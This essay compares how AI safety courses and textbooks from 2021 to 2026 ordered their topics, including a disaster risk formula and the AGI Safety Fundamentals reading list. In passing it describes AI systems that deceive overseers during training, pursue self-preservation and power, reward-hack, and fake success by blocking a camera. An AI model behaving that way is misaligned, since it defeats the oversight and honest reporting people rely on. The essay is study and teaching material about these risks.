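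The course covered existential risk last, apart from an overview in the introductory lecture. According to the announcement, this is typical of a topics course, which ends with the broader importance of what students have learned. The order also suited an audience that might have left if the first lecture had been about human extinction. The subject was still important to the course, because the description in the Center for AI Safety's *Introduction to ML Safety* repository presents all the technical topics as ways "to reduce existential risks".

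The course's omissions and length also had practical causes. It left out research areas without an experimental machine learning component, including some that its creators may have valued. A lecture on reducing power-seeking in AI systems wasn't ready at launch because there was so little experimental work to teach.

The course placed some topics in different areas from the paper. The paper discusses honesty as part of monitoring, since an honest model is easier to supervise, but the course covers it in an alignment lecture. Proxy gaming moved partly from alignment to monitoring, where a lecture treats it as something to detect. The course also added cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems could work together without destructive conflict, as a third topic in systemic safety. The paper had mentioned it as a possible addition.

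The repository also has a different name for the third area, "Control", which includes lectures on honesty, value learning, machine ethics and "intrasystem goals", the goals that parts of a system adopt for themselves. The repository's description is probably later than the launch, because it has "Safety Engineering" where the announcement has "Hazard Analysis". However, *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)*, a notice for a run of the course from February to April 2023, still uses "alignment". The repository gives neither a date nor a reason for the new name.

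Only the wording seems to have changed. In *AI Safety*, a video version of the lectures, Hendrycks defines the area in the same words as the repository, as reducing the hazards inherent in machine learning systems, and calls it alignment. "Alignment" already had varying definitions, according to the announcement, which may be why someone looked for another word. The meaning of "control" varies too. In the 2015 agenda by Russell and colleagues, it meant people's ability to correct a running system, which is different from teaching a model ethics.

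### The disaster risk formula

The safety engineering unit taught a formula that ties the four areas together. Hendrycks and Mazeika give it in this form:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how common and how severe a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with that source, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Drivers can reduce the risk from crashes by driving more slowly (less hazard), choosing safer roads (less exposure) or wearing a seatbelt (less vulnerability).

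Hendrycks and Mazeika then match each research area to the factors it addresses. Alignment reduces hazards that come from the AI system itself, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety is meant to reduce all three.

Suppose a hospital's booking agent wrongly postpones 20 operations a month. Staff fail to notice half of these mistakes, and one in ten of the unnoticed mistakes harms a patient. The risk is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one harmed patient a month.

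| Change | Hazard | Exposure | Vulnerability | Patients harmed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Better alignment halves the mistakes | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Better monitoring leaves one mistake in ten unnoticed | 20 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Systemic safety cuts every factor by a fifth | 16 | 0.4 | 0.08 | about 0.5 |

Because the factors multiply, small improvements to all of them can do as much as a large improvement to one. This is a good argument for working on several areas at once.

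In a longer version of the formula, Hendrycks and Mazeika divide the product by the "ability to cope", or how well one can recover once something has gone wrong. If the hospital's ability and risk both start at 1 and surgeons double the ability, say by keeping an emergency theatre free, the risk falls to 0.5. If the ability instead drops to 0.1, the risk rises to 10.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that people may have no ability to cope if they lose control of a powerful AI system, and that an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition. They conclude from the formula that the risk of such events is "limitlessly great". But division by zero has no defined result, and the formula gives implausible results well before the ability to cope reaches zero. At 0.01, for example, the hospital's 20 postponements would harm 100 patients a month. Hendrycks and Mazeika also say that the equation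 is notional and that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so it can't support a conclusion about infinite quantities. Infinite risks would also be useless for setting priorities, because every existential threat would rank equally. Prevention does still matter more when recovery is impossible.

### Whether the formula yields four areas

The course's *Schedule* puts the "disaster risk equation" and the "decomposition of safety areas" in the same lecture, before students have studied any of the areas. This makes the areas look like a consequence of the equation.

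The written record suggests that the areas came before the formula. The main text of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* introduces and defends them without it. The idea appears only in a footnote to an appendix, which gives the example of a wet floor, where people who heed the warning sign are less exposed and the elderly are more vulnerable to a fall. The footnote matches robustness, monitoring and alignment to the three factors but doesn't mention the fourth area. Hendrycks and Mazeika write only that "we can view" the areas as addressing different parts of the formula.

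The match is also incomplete, because systemic safety doesn't correspond to any factor and no area covers the ability to cope. Someone who started from the longer formula would probably have included an area for recovery, with research on backups, emergency plans and ways to shut down a system that has spread to many computers. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend fail-safes and preparing for crises, but they don't make them an area of research. They also offer another division, in which a large share of safety research falls under AI security, transparency and machine ethics, and this alternative would be hard to explain if the formula dictated the areas.

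Robustness has no row in the hospital table because the vulnerable party there is the patient, and a more robust booking agent doesn't make a patient with a weak heart less fragile. Robustness makes the AI system less vulnerable to hazards such as forged referral letters. The formula handles that case well if the letters are the hazard and the agent is the thing at risk. But for alignment, the agent is the hazard and people are at risk. Robustness and alignment therefore usually belong in separate calculations about different hazards, although Hendrycks and Mazeika present the equation as a breakdown of the risk from a single hazard.

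The formula seems loosely fitted to the list, but it can still be useful for teaching. It shows students that a danger can be reduced in several ways, and the factor with no match on the list draws attention to recovery.

### Objections from participants

An engineer from the oil and gas industry who took the course soon after its release posted a long review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer had never worked in machine learning and had watched the videos and skimmed the questions without doing the full programme, so the review is weak evidence of how well the course taught machine learning. But the reviewer knew industrial safety and liked seeing its methods applied to AI. Thomas Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, added replies.

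The reviewer found the four categories "rather fuzzy" and asked why a model whose goals carry over reliably from training to use isn't aligned as well as robust. The reviewer's suggested answer was that developers might have trained it towards the wrong goal. That separates most cases, but goal misgeneralization is still hard to place. The 2021 paper treats the assistant that books the wrong flight as a robustness problem, but the assistant is also pursuing a goal its user didn't intend, which is misalignment. When a reader of the course announcement proposed adding a paper on goal misgeneralization, the organisers provisionally put it under monitoring, with emergent behaviour.

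The reviewer also doubted that every area was a barrier as the Swiss cheese model uses the term. Monitoring seemed to identify dangers without preventing them, and systemic safety seemed too diffuse to stop anything. Woodside replied that an anomaly detector could take an AI system out of use in situations where it would be dangerous, and that keeping attackers from stealing a model is certainly a barrier. Both replies are fair, but the first depends on someone acting on the alarm, and in the hospital an ignored alarm would not reduce exposure.

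The reviewer preferred the usual engineering formula for risk, which multiplies the probability of an event by the severity of its consequences. Prevention lowers the probability, and protective measures lower the severity. This formula is simpler and avoids division by zero, because a poor ability to recover just makes the consequences more severe. However, it does not help divide research into areas, which was the purpose of the course's formula.

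"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" says that its areas depend on one another, which answers part of the complaint about fuzziness. Defences can overlap and still protect people, and a hospital doesn't need to decide whether a second signature on a form is monitoring or management. The boundaries matter more to someone who counts the layers to judge how safe a system is, or who looks through the list for gaps. They also matter to someone who judges priorities by the length of each area, since moving honesty into alignment was enough to make that area a lecture longer.

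The reviewer's other main objection was that the course lacked concrete threat models, meaning step-by-step accounts of how a present-day system could lead to a catastrophe. The reviewer thought the closing unit relied on surface-level arguments and the opinions of famous people. They found weaponized AI the clearest case, but had trouble seeing how a deceptive or persuasive system would end in disaster, or which of the course's techniques would prevent it. One commenter agreed that the course should describe more ways AI could go wrong, and should do so near the beginning to motivate the technical material.

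Another commenter defended the arrangement. They said the course was for both people already worried about existential risk and people interested only in the technical content, and a heavy emphasis on catastrophe could drive the second group away. The reviewer answered that it might then be better to remove the unit than to keep it without proper arguments. Woodside pointed out that the unit was still unfinished. The syllabus in the repository now lists "Future Scenarios" and "Selection Pressures" in that unit, which is still at the end of the course.

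## 2021 to 2023: The AGI Safety Fundamentals reading list and its first textbook

Unlike *Introduction to ML Safety*, which left existential risk until its last unit, the older online course AGI Safety Fundamentals began with the prospect of very capable AI and built everything else on it. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled its reading list. The early rounds were run by Effective Altruism Cambridge, a local group in a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds (2023) recalls taking the course in 2021 and later being paid to lead groups. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that grew out of the Cambridge group, took over the course and renamed it AI Alignment.

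Participants needed to know some statistics but no machine learning. They spent about two hours a week on the readings and an exercise, then met in groups of four to six with a facilitator for an hour and a half. After the last readings, they had four weeks for a project of their own. The readings were blog posts, papers and videos by many people. Ngo wrote a short introduction to each week explaining how the readings fitted together, so his reasons for the order are on record.

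### What moved between late 2022 and early 2023

Both versions below also had an optional week on machine learning at the start.

| Week | Late 2022 | Early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence |
| 3 | Threat models and types of solutions | Goal misgeneralization |
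| 4 | Learning from humans | Task decomposition for scalable oversight |
| 5 | Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight |
| 6 | Interpretability | Interpretability |
| 7 | Agent foundations, AI governance and careers | Governance, or agent foundations |

In late 2022, week 2 covered reward misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective), goal misgeneralization, and instrumental convergence (the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to seek power). A few months later, goal misgeneralization had its own week. The week on threat models was gone, and its readings had moved to other weeks. For example, an essay on how AI progress might suddenly accelerate moved to week 1, and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* moved to week 3.

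Learning from human feedback had been the first group of remedies in the course, but in 2023 BlueDot Impact moved it to the problems, placing it beside examples of badly specified rewards in the readings for *Unit 2*. This makes sense if human approval is just another kind of reward, with faults of its own.

The move left room for a second week on oversight. The new week 5 combined methods, previously spread over two weeks, in which one AI system criticises, attacks or argues against another.

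The late 2022 version put governance, career advice and agent foundations into a single week, Week 7. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of how an AI system could reason about a world it is part of. In early 2023 governance was the default, but each group could choose agent foundations instead. Reynolds preferred governance, but his group chose agent foundations. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*, the archived form of that year's course, has separate units for the two topics.

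### The argument from capability to oversight

Ngo said the first half of the course covered the motivation for AGI safety and the second half covered proposals for technical solutions. In the late 2022 version, most weeks introduce a premise that the next week depends on.

Week 1 presents the case that AGI is plausible. Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods using a lot of computation win in the end. Such methods rely less on human design, so Ngo concluded that people might build an AGI while knowing very little about how it thinks. Another reading estimates how much computation it would take to train networks as large as a human brain to do highly impactful tasks. It finds that such training will probably be feasible within four decades, though the estimate is very uncertain. Ngo asked groups not to dwell on the date, because most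 of the course doesn't depend on it.

If people don't design a system's thinking directly, its goals have to come from training, which is the subject of week 2. The reward may be wrong, as with the robot that closes its eyes, but a system can also learn a bad goal from a correct reward. Ngo explained that training uses the reward to adjust a system's behaviour, but the system doesn't use the reward while it is playing a game of StarCraft, for example. It may therefore learn to pursue something that only accompanied high rewards, such as gathering resources. He compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although humans came to care about other things.

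The argument also depends on AI systems being as capable as those discussed in week 1, since a robot vacuum cleaner with the wrong goal would only make a mess. In a reading from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any goal would give an AGI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. In one discussion prompt, Ngo asks whether this premise would still hold for an AGI that cared only about the near future.

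The week 3 readings describe how misaligned goals could lead to catastrophe. In one scenario, AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until nobody can keep up. Christiano describes two others that could come earlier, so the argument doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the problem lists of 2016 and 2021, suggests that people would release a misaligned system because it would deceive them during training. This explanation depends on week 2, because a system needs goals of its own before it has a reason to hide them.

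Week 4 examines why having systems learn from people, an obvious remedy, may not be enough. A system that only imitates people has little incentive to misbehave, but it is hard to make it better than they are. Training on human ratings can reward good solutions that nobody had thought of, but also tricks. Reynolds describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but instead put itself between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have succeeded.

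The methods in week 5 are meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided. In one experiment, a model summarised short sections of a novel and then summarised those summaries, which let people check the work without reading the whole book. In another method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. *Debate update*, also on the list, describes a serious problem with this method. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a later syllabus with many of the same readings, explains that in the worst case the judge might have to settle a prohibitively large number of smaller claims. According to Ngo, the week 5 methods had stronger arguments that they would work on AGI than the week 4 methods did, but they had been tested less on existing problems, and no method had both advantages.

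Week 6 covers another way people might check whether a system is safe, by looking inside it when they can't tell from its behaviour. In one exercise, Ngo raised the concern that this could fail too, because training a network to lose a bad trait might only spread the trait around the network, where researchers could no longer detect it.

The course could have presented some of this in another order. The spring 2025 syllabus starts with reward misspecification and doesn't discuss the pace of AI progress until week 3. A student can understand a badly chosen reward without believing that AGI is near. The syllabus also covers interpretability two weeks before scalable oversight. But it still puts misspecification before goal misgeneralization, and both before the remedies. Students need to know why ordinary human feedback might fail before they can see the point of debate between AI systems.

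### Misuse and competition come late

In this argument, the developers mean well but the system may go wrong. Misuse doesn't fit because the system may be doing exactly what its user wants. In the case of the bribed hospital clerk, a booking agent that faithfully followed instructions would have no goal of its own and would have deceived nobody. Making AI systems do what their users want could even make the clerk's fraud easier.

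In week 3, Ngo emphasised deception as the explanation for the release of a misaligned system. Competition between companies could have been another, but he included Andrew Critch's essay on how coordination failures could end in catastrophe only as optional reading. *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of an early Cambridge version, requires the same essay in the second of two weeks on threat models. Competition can therefore fit into the argument, although it isn't clear whether Ngo or the people who adapted his list made the essay required.

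A reading by Jesse Clifton on failures to cooperate and conflict between AI systems also became easier to miss. In late 2022 it was a core reading on governance, but by early 2023 Reynolds listed it under agent foundations, so a group that took the default option wouldn't have read it.

Ngo raised misuse in week 7 of the late 2022 version, in a prompt asking participants how worried they are about misuse, structural risk and accidents. He explained there that he rarely called misalignment an accident risk, because "deliberate" misbehaviour by an AI system is quite different from a standard accident. In the early adaptation, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay on structural risk likewise comes late, in the last week of readings.

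Ngo's list was for a course on alignment, and a separate governance course ran alongside it, so the late position of misuse and competition doesn't show that he thought them unimportant. Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) still listed the two curricula separately in October 2023. But the order affected what participants learned, because many didn't finish. Markov Grey, who took part in five cohorts as a participant or facilitator, noticed that about half the participants tended to leave by the fourth week. Often only two or three of the original ten or twelve were still attending regularly at the end, according to a funding pitch that he and his co-authors posted on Manifund. Most people in such a group would have heard the argument about misaligned goals and missed the week on governance. These are one person's observations, though, and he was raising money for an alternative.

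### From reading list to textbook

The alternative to the reading list was a textbook by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Markov Grey and Jeanne Salle, which later became the AI Safety Atlas. They adapted it from the Turing Seminar, an accredited course at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay in France, which Segerie had loosely based on AGI Safety Fundamentals. Students in the seminar and at Machine Learning for Good (ML4Good) bootcamps read early versions, and their questions helped the writers revise the text. Grey had also written a one-page summary of each item on the 2022 reading list, and these summaries circulated among groups that had no time to read the originals.

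In their pitch on Manifund, the writers complained that existing courses relied on a "patchwork" of links to posts and papers that varied in style and technical depth. Many assumed knowledge that newcomers didn't have. A student who followed one link often had to follow several more to understand it, so the advertised reading times were far too short. Writers also might use different terms for the same idea, such as "reward hacking", "specification gaming" or "proxy gaming".

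The plan for the book had ten chapters, in this order:

| Planned chapter | Nearest week of the course |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities | Week 1 |
| Risk landscape | Week 3 in late 2022 |
| Solution landscape | Week 3 in late 2022 |
| Reward misspecification | Week 2 in early 2023 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Week 3 in early 2023 |
| Oversight | Weeks 4 and 5 in early 2023 |
| Interpretability | Week 6 |
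| Agent foundations | Week 7 |
| Evaluations | None |
| AI governance | Week 7 |

The early drafts stayed even closer to the course. *AI Safety 101* (markov, 2023), a series that Grey began posting on the forum LessWrong in October 2023, covers debate in Chapter 5.1 and adversarial training in Chapter 5.2, both topics from week 5 of that year's course. The later plan combined them with task decomposition in a single chapter on oversight. It also restored the survey of threats and solutions that the course had dropped in early 2023, placing it before the technical chapters, and kept governance last.

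Writing a continuous text meant making decisions that Ngo could leave to the people he linked to, including which terms to use. Grey's draft chapter, *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification*, treats reward misspecification and "outer alignment" as the same thing. It explains rewards and Goodhart's law first, so that readers know why a reasonable-looking reward can fail. The articles on a reading list can each define terms differently, so students have to work out whether two names mean the same thing.

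The writers also had to decide how to handle disagreement. Ngo could list a very pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky and follow it with Christiano's reply, without saying who was right. Textbook writers can report both views too, but they have to summarise them fairly and decide whether later chapters will rely on either.

Reynolds recorded 80 to 110 minutes of material for each of the seven weeks, but a textbook chapter has no fixed length. Segerie, Grey and Salle planned to summarise each chapter in a page and each section in a paragraph, and to put proofs and code in appendices, so that readers could choose how much detail they wanted.

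They also had to decide which gaps to fill. Textbook writers can add explanations that nobody has written yet, which a reading list can't include. But they have to rewrite those explanations when the field changes, which is more work than replacing a link in a list.

According to the pitch on Manifund, 90 per cent of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot Impact's materials. The pitch doesn't give the number of respondents, and Segerie had taught at six of the bootcamps, so this preference is weak evidence that the book taught them better. The evidence of demand was stronger, because groups in Germany and Russia had started using the unfinished text without telling the writers.

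### BlueDot Impact's technical course in 2026

BlueDot Impact replaced the 2023 course with a new curriculum in 2024. By 2026 the nearest equivalent was BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free online course that takes about 30 hours over six days or six weeks. It is for technical people who want to make AI "aligned, controlled and hard to misuse". BlueDot Impact lists six units:

1. The technical challenge with AI
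2. Training safer models
3. Detecting danger
4. Understanding AI
5. Minimising harm
6. Start contributing

Scalable oversight had two weeks in 2023 but no longer has its own unit. A reading on scaling human feedback is now one of three core readings under "More safety techniques" in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*. The course covers evaluations more than it did, and participants can study how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models.

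The evidence for the argument has also changed. In a follow-on curriculum for the original course, Ngo had warned that alignment research was often speculative because it concerned systems that didn't exist yet. The first unit in 2026 includes *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* and a reading on the risks of many AI systems interacting. A separate course, AGI Strategy, now covers the wider case about where AI is heading, including the incentives of the people developing it, and BlueDot Impact recommends taking it first. Governance and biosecurity also have their own courses.

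## 2024: the Center for AI Safety's textbook

BlueDot Impact spread the subject over several courses, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety put most of it into one book, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. The text was free to read online by May 2024, when the Center invited applications for a course based on it. An open-access copy of the print edition, which is dated 2025, came out in December 2024.

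Hendrycks wrote *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* for readers who haven't studied AI or philosophy. He argues that understanding AI risk takes knowledge of several disciplines, which no single text had brought together. He also thinks most people approach the subject with "largely implicit conceptual models", and wants to replace these with explicit ones that have proved useful in other fields. Someone who pictures AI as a tool, for example, may look only for bad users and miss the risk that an AI could have bad goals of its own. Hendrycks chose frameworks that apply to people, companies and states as well as AI systems, hoping readers could still use them after the technology had changed.

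### Three parts and eight chapters

The page counts below are from the open-access PDF. Each count covers the first page of a chapter through the last page before the next chapter or part title. The counts total 488 pages, excluding the introduction, references and index.

| Part | Chapter | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Societal-Scale Risks | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks | 48 | 9.8% |
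| | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals | 64 | 13.1% |
| Safety | 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 | 12.5% |
| | 4. Safety Engineering | 62 | 12.7% |
| | 5. Complex Systems | 41 | 8.4% |
| Ethics and Society | 6. Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics | 79 | 16.2% |
| | 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 | 17.2% |
| | 8. Governance | 49 | 10.0% |

The November 2024 preprint of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* has 603 pages, so page counts from the two versions shouldn't be mixed.

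Chapter 1 surveys the possible catastrophes, and Chapter 2 explains how current AI works, on the grounds that people can't reduce the risks without understanding the technology. Hendrycks treats intelligence as a matter of degree. A system can be dangerous without general intelligence; an autonomous armed drone is one example. He also explains scaling laws, equations for how a model's performance improves with more data and a larger model. The chapter ends with three pages on the speed of AI development. An older contents list in the Center for AI Safety's *Take Action* has no such section, so Hendrycks seems to have added it before the book went to print.

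Chapter 3 is about making a single AI system safe. Chapter 4 is about the organisations that build and run such systems, which Hendrycks argues need a strong safety culture so that they don't put profit first. He kept the disaster risk formula from the 2022 course, but now puts the classic equation, probability times severity, before it. He also devotes 18 pages to rare, extreme events, which can dominate an average. Suppose 99 hospital errors cost £1,000 each and one costs £1 million. The average is £10,990, about eleven times the cost of a typical error, so a manager who had seen only typical errors would badly underestimate the risk.

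In Chapter 5, Hendrycks treats both AI models and societies as complex systems, whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts. He uses this to explain why developers may struggle to predict how an AI system will respond to outside pressure, or to control the goals that emerge inside it. He also includes a section on how attempts to fix a complex system can go wrong.

Chapter 6 is about what a controllable AI system should aim for. Hendrycks goes through candidates including the law, fairness, economic growth, people's preferences and their happiness, and discusses the problems with each. He then covers ways of adding up the welfare of different people. The chapter ends with moral uncertainty and the idea of a "moral parliament", in which delegates for rival ethical theories would bargain over what to do.

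Chapter 7 uses game theory to explain how sensible people, companies or countries can end up with a result that none of them wants. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the hospital software from earlier. Suppose two suppliers each earn £3 million if both leave their alarms on. If one switches its alarm off to make its product look smoother, it earns £4 million and its rival earns £1 million. If both switch them off, each earns £2 million. Each supplier earns £1 million more by switching its alarm off, whatever the other does, so both do it. Each then earns £2 million instead of £3 million, and the hospitals have no alarm. The chapter also covers repeated games, where suppliers who expect to meet again may have reasons to cooperate. It applies bargaining theory to conflict and evolutionary theory to competition.

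Chapter 8, on governance, discusses how widely people should have access to powerful AI, then what companies, national governments and international agreements can do.

Seven appendices are on the website but not in the printed book:

- A: Normative Ethics
- B: Utility Functions
- C: Reinforcement Learning
- D: Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions
- E: Evolutionary Game Theory
- F: Other Cooperation Mechanisms
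- G: Intrasystem Conflict Causes

Judging by their titles, the last three extend Chapter 7, which is already the longest.

### How much of Chapter 1 comes from 2023

Most of the material in the first chapter predates the book. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) had already divided the subject into the same four sources of risk, in the same order: malicious use, the AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. In the AI race, competition pushes companies and countries to deploy AI in unsafe ways, although this is in nobody's interest. Organizational risks are accidents that happen because AI systems and the organizations developing them are complex.

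Both texts classify the four sources, in that order, as intentional, structural, accidental and internal. They also share long passages almost word for word, including an opening on the Cuban Missile Crisis and an account of the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Many of the edits are tiny. For example, "The world as we know it is not normal" became "The world as we know it today is not normal".

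The larger changes are cuts. Hendrycks left out the 2023 paper's practical suggestions for each source of risk, its description of what success would look like, and its appendix of frequently asked questions. The introduction to malicious use in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* still says the section will finish with strategies for reducing the risk, but it finishes with a short story about extremists who use a leaked AI model to make a virus. Hendrycks also added some paragraphs that point readers to later chapters.

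The paper's intended audience helps explain the chapter's style and perhaps its order. Hendrycks and colleagues usually wrote for AI researchers, but they wanted this paper to reach everyone, so they used stories, pictures and simpler language. They also described the problems of rogue AI as "more technical than the first three sources of risk", which is a good reason to put rogue AI last in a text for the general public.

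### The arguments behind the four sources

The chapter's discussion of malicious use begins with bioterrorism. The chapter cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills, training and equipment to create new pathogens. It claims that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, and that AI assistants could multiply it many times over. If the number rose to 3 million, the risk would be 100 times as high. However, this calculation assumes that the newcomers would be as likely to attack, and to succeed, as those who have the skills now. They might be less competent than trained biologists or more inclined to violence, so the true multiple could be lower or higher.

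According to the same section, a government could make terrorism harder by keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. But the government could then use AI for surveillance and censorship, and might never lose power. Hendrycks also counts this top-down control as malicious use.

The AI race involves armies as well as companies. As weapons get faster, commanders have less time to think and more reason to let machines decide. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of American missiles, judged it a false alarm and ignored it. Hendrycks argues that an AI system in his place could have started a nuclear war. The section then describes competition as a kind of natural selection. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this process could favour selfish AI systems and eventually lead them to displace humanity.

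Organizational risks are accidents like Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An AI company might leak a dangerous model, neglect safety research or ignore worried staff. It might also mistake research that makes AI more capable for research that makes it safer.

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* bases its argument about rogue AIs on three premises, which Hendrycks calls plausible but not certain. The first is that people have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents. The second is that perfectly controlled agents are probably harder to build than imperfectly controlled ones, which may still seem good enough to deploy, partly because of competition. The third is that some of the imperfectly controlled agents will seek power over humans. If all three are true, humanity could lose control of its future.

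The second premise depends partly on the AI race. Competition also starts all three main examples in the section on how the risks are connected. In one, a company in a race saves money on security, and its AI system is stolen and ends up with people who want to do harm. In another, a race and poor safety practices lead to the release of a system that nobody can control. In the third, an arms race produces more powerful and autonomous weapons, which would make any loss of control deadlier. If "primary" means the risk that causes the others, the AI race is the strongest candidate in this chapter. But Hendrycks also writes that severe malicious use could destabilise society and make the other risks more likely.

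### Why the detailed chapters run in reverse

In his introduction, Hendrycks matches each source of risk to the chapter that covers it in depth. The chapters cover these sources in the opposite order from the overview.

| Source of risk, in the order of the overview | Pages in Chapter 1 | Detailed chapter | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 8 | 8. Governance | 49 |
| AI race | 14 | 7. Collective Action Problems | 84 |
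| Organizational risks | 9 | 4. Safety Engineering | 62 |
| Rogue AIs | 11 | 3. Single-Agent Safety | 61 |

The overview puts malicious use first and rogue AI last, and the later chapters do the reverse. At most one of these orders can be a ranking by danger, and probably neither is. Hendrycks says that some of his scenarios are more likely than others, but he doesn't use the order to show which. He calls the empowerment of malicious actors "one of the most severe threats" of the coming decades, but that phrase doesn't rank it above the other three.

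Both orders make sense for teaching. The overview goes from the familiar to the technical. The detailed chapters start with one AI system and widen to organisations, then to rivals and governments. Hendrycks explains part of this order in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*. Chapter 2 comes before Chapter 3 because it gives readers the technical background they need. Once readers know how to make a system safe, he asks how people should direct it, which leads to ethics and then to coordination. He also calls the book "somewhat modular" and invites readers to choose their own chapters, so the order can't have mattered much to him.

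The four topics are more consistent in length than in position. The AI race is the longest, with a third of their total pages in both the overview and the detailed chapters. But Chapter 7 also has to introduce game theory to readers who have never seen it, which takes 34 pages, including 15 on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Hendrycks calls the match between risks and chapters "imperfect" because many of the ideas apply to several risks. He gives a slightly different version at the end of Chapter 1, where organizational risks go with both Safety Engineering and Complex Systems. Those two chapters total 103 pages, 19 more than the chapter on the AI race, so which risk gets the most space depends on the version used.

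Chapter 8, on governance, fits its assigned risk least well. None of its section titles mentions malicious use. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested several of its subjects in their 2023 paper, but as responses to different risks. They proposed legal liability for developers to counter malicious use, international coordination and public control of AI to slow the race, and better information security to prevent organisational accidents. The chapter's 49 pages therefore should not be counted as pages on malicious use.

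Chapters 2 and 6 don't match any single source of risk in either version. Chapter 2 is background, and Chapter 6 covers the choice of values, which Hendrycks describes as a general factor that can make many of the risks better or worse. The two chapters take up 143 pages, or 29 per cent of the book.

### What happened to the four areas of 2021

Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety made up the whole of the 2021 problem list. They are now four sections of Chapter 3:

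| Section | Pages |
|---|---|
| 3.2 Monitoring | 17 |
| 3.3 Robustness | 15 |
| 3.4 Alignment | 19 |
| 3.5 Systemic Safety | 2 |

That is 53 pages, or 11 per cent of the book. Monitoring now comes before robustness, and the other two have kept their places. The new order would fit the 2021 importance ratings, which favoured monitoring, and the change of audience from machine learning researchers to newcomers. The monitoring section begins with the point that nobody fully understands what happens inside these systems, which is more useful for newcomers to learn first.

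The headings are the same, but many of the topics under them have moved. The table compares some of the 2021 problems with their closest matches in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*.

| Problem in 2021 | Area in 2021 | Nearest place in the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Black swans | Robustness | Chapter 4, Safety Engineering |
| Attackers | Robustness | 3.3 Robustness |
| Anomaly detection | Monitoring | 3.2 Monitoring |
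| Hidden functionality | Monitoring | 3.2 Monitoring and 3.3 Robustness |
| Proxy gaming | Alignment | 3.3 Robustness |
| Value learning | Alignment | Chapter 6, mainly wellbeing, preferences and happiness |
| Value clarification | Alignment | Chapter 6, mainly moral uncertainty |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic safety | 3.5 Systemic Safety and Chapter 8 |

Hendrycks now classes proxy gaming as a robustness problem because a system that finds loopholes in its objective resembles an attacker who finds weaknesses in a model. His example is from Hanoi in 1902, when the French colonial government paid people for rats' tails to reduce the number of rats. Some people bred rats, and others cut off the tails and let the animals go.

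The monitoring section covers abilities and goals that nobody designed. In one experiment at OpenAI, AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room with boxes and ramps. The researchers rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but the hiders learned to build forts, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps away at the edges of the room, the seekers found a quirk in the simulation that let them ride on top of a box.

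Hendrycks extends this from abilities to goals. His main concern there is close to goal misgeneralization. Systems could also come to value for its own sake something they first used only as a means, as people sometimes do with money.

Alignment has changed most since 2021, when much of it was about giving AI systems good values. Most of the textbook's alignment section is about systems that deceive people or seek power, and the discussion of values is in Chapter 6, under ethics. One of Hendrycks's arguments supports keeping the two apart. He points out that sociopaths know right from wrong but don't always act on it, so better knowledge of human values won't by itself stop an AI system from deceiving people.

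### Where the added disciplines find danger

Someone who read only Chapter 3 would see AI risk mainly as a set of faults in AI systems, although a few pages deal with people who use AI to seek power and with competition that encourages power-seeking. The other disciplines emphasize different sources of risk. An engineer would look at how a company is run, and a game theorist at its rivals. Someone who studies complex systems might expect a repair to cause new problems. An ethicist would worry that a system's owners might intend the wrong thing, even if the system works exactly as they intended.

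This division covers every version of the hospital case. The clerk who takes bribes comes under malicious use, and the supplier's missing alarm comes under both the AI race and organizational risks. The booking agent that keeps the average wait short in a way that harms heart patients is an example of proxy gaming. Chapter 6 deals with whether the average was a fair target. A reader who wants to understand this one death therefore has to consult at least four chapters.

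Hendrycks also had practical reasons for the breadth. He writes in Chapter 1 that efforts to prevent existential risk have traditionally concentrated on targeted work such as technical control, and that broader measures are now needed. In his view, existential risks grow out of smaller ones. For example, disinformation already does harm, and AI could make it so much worse that people lose any shared sense of what is true.

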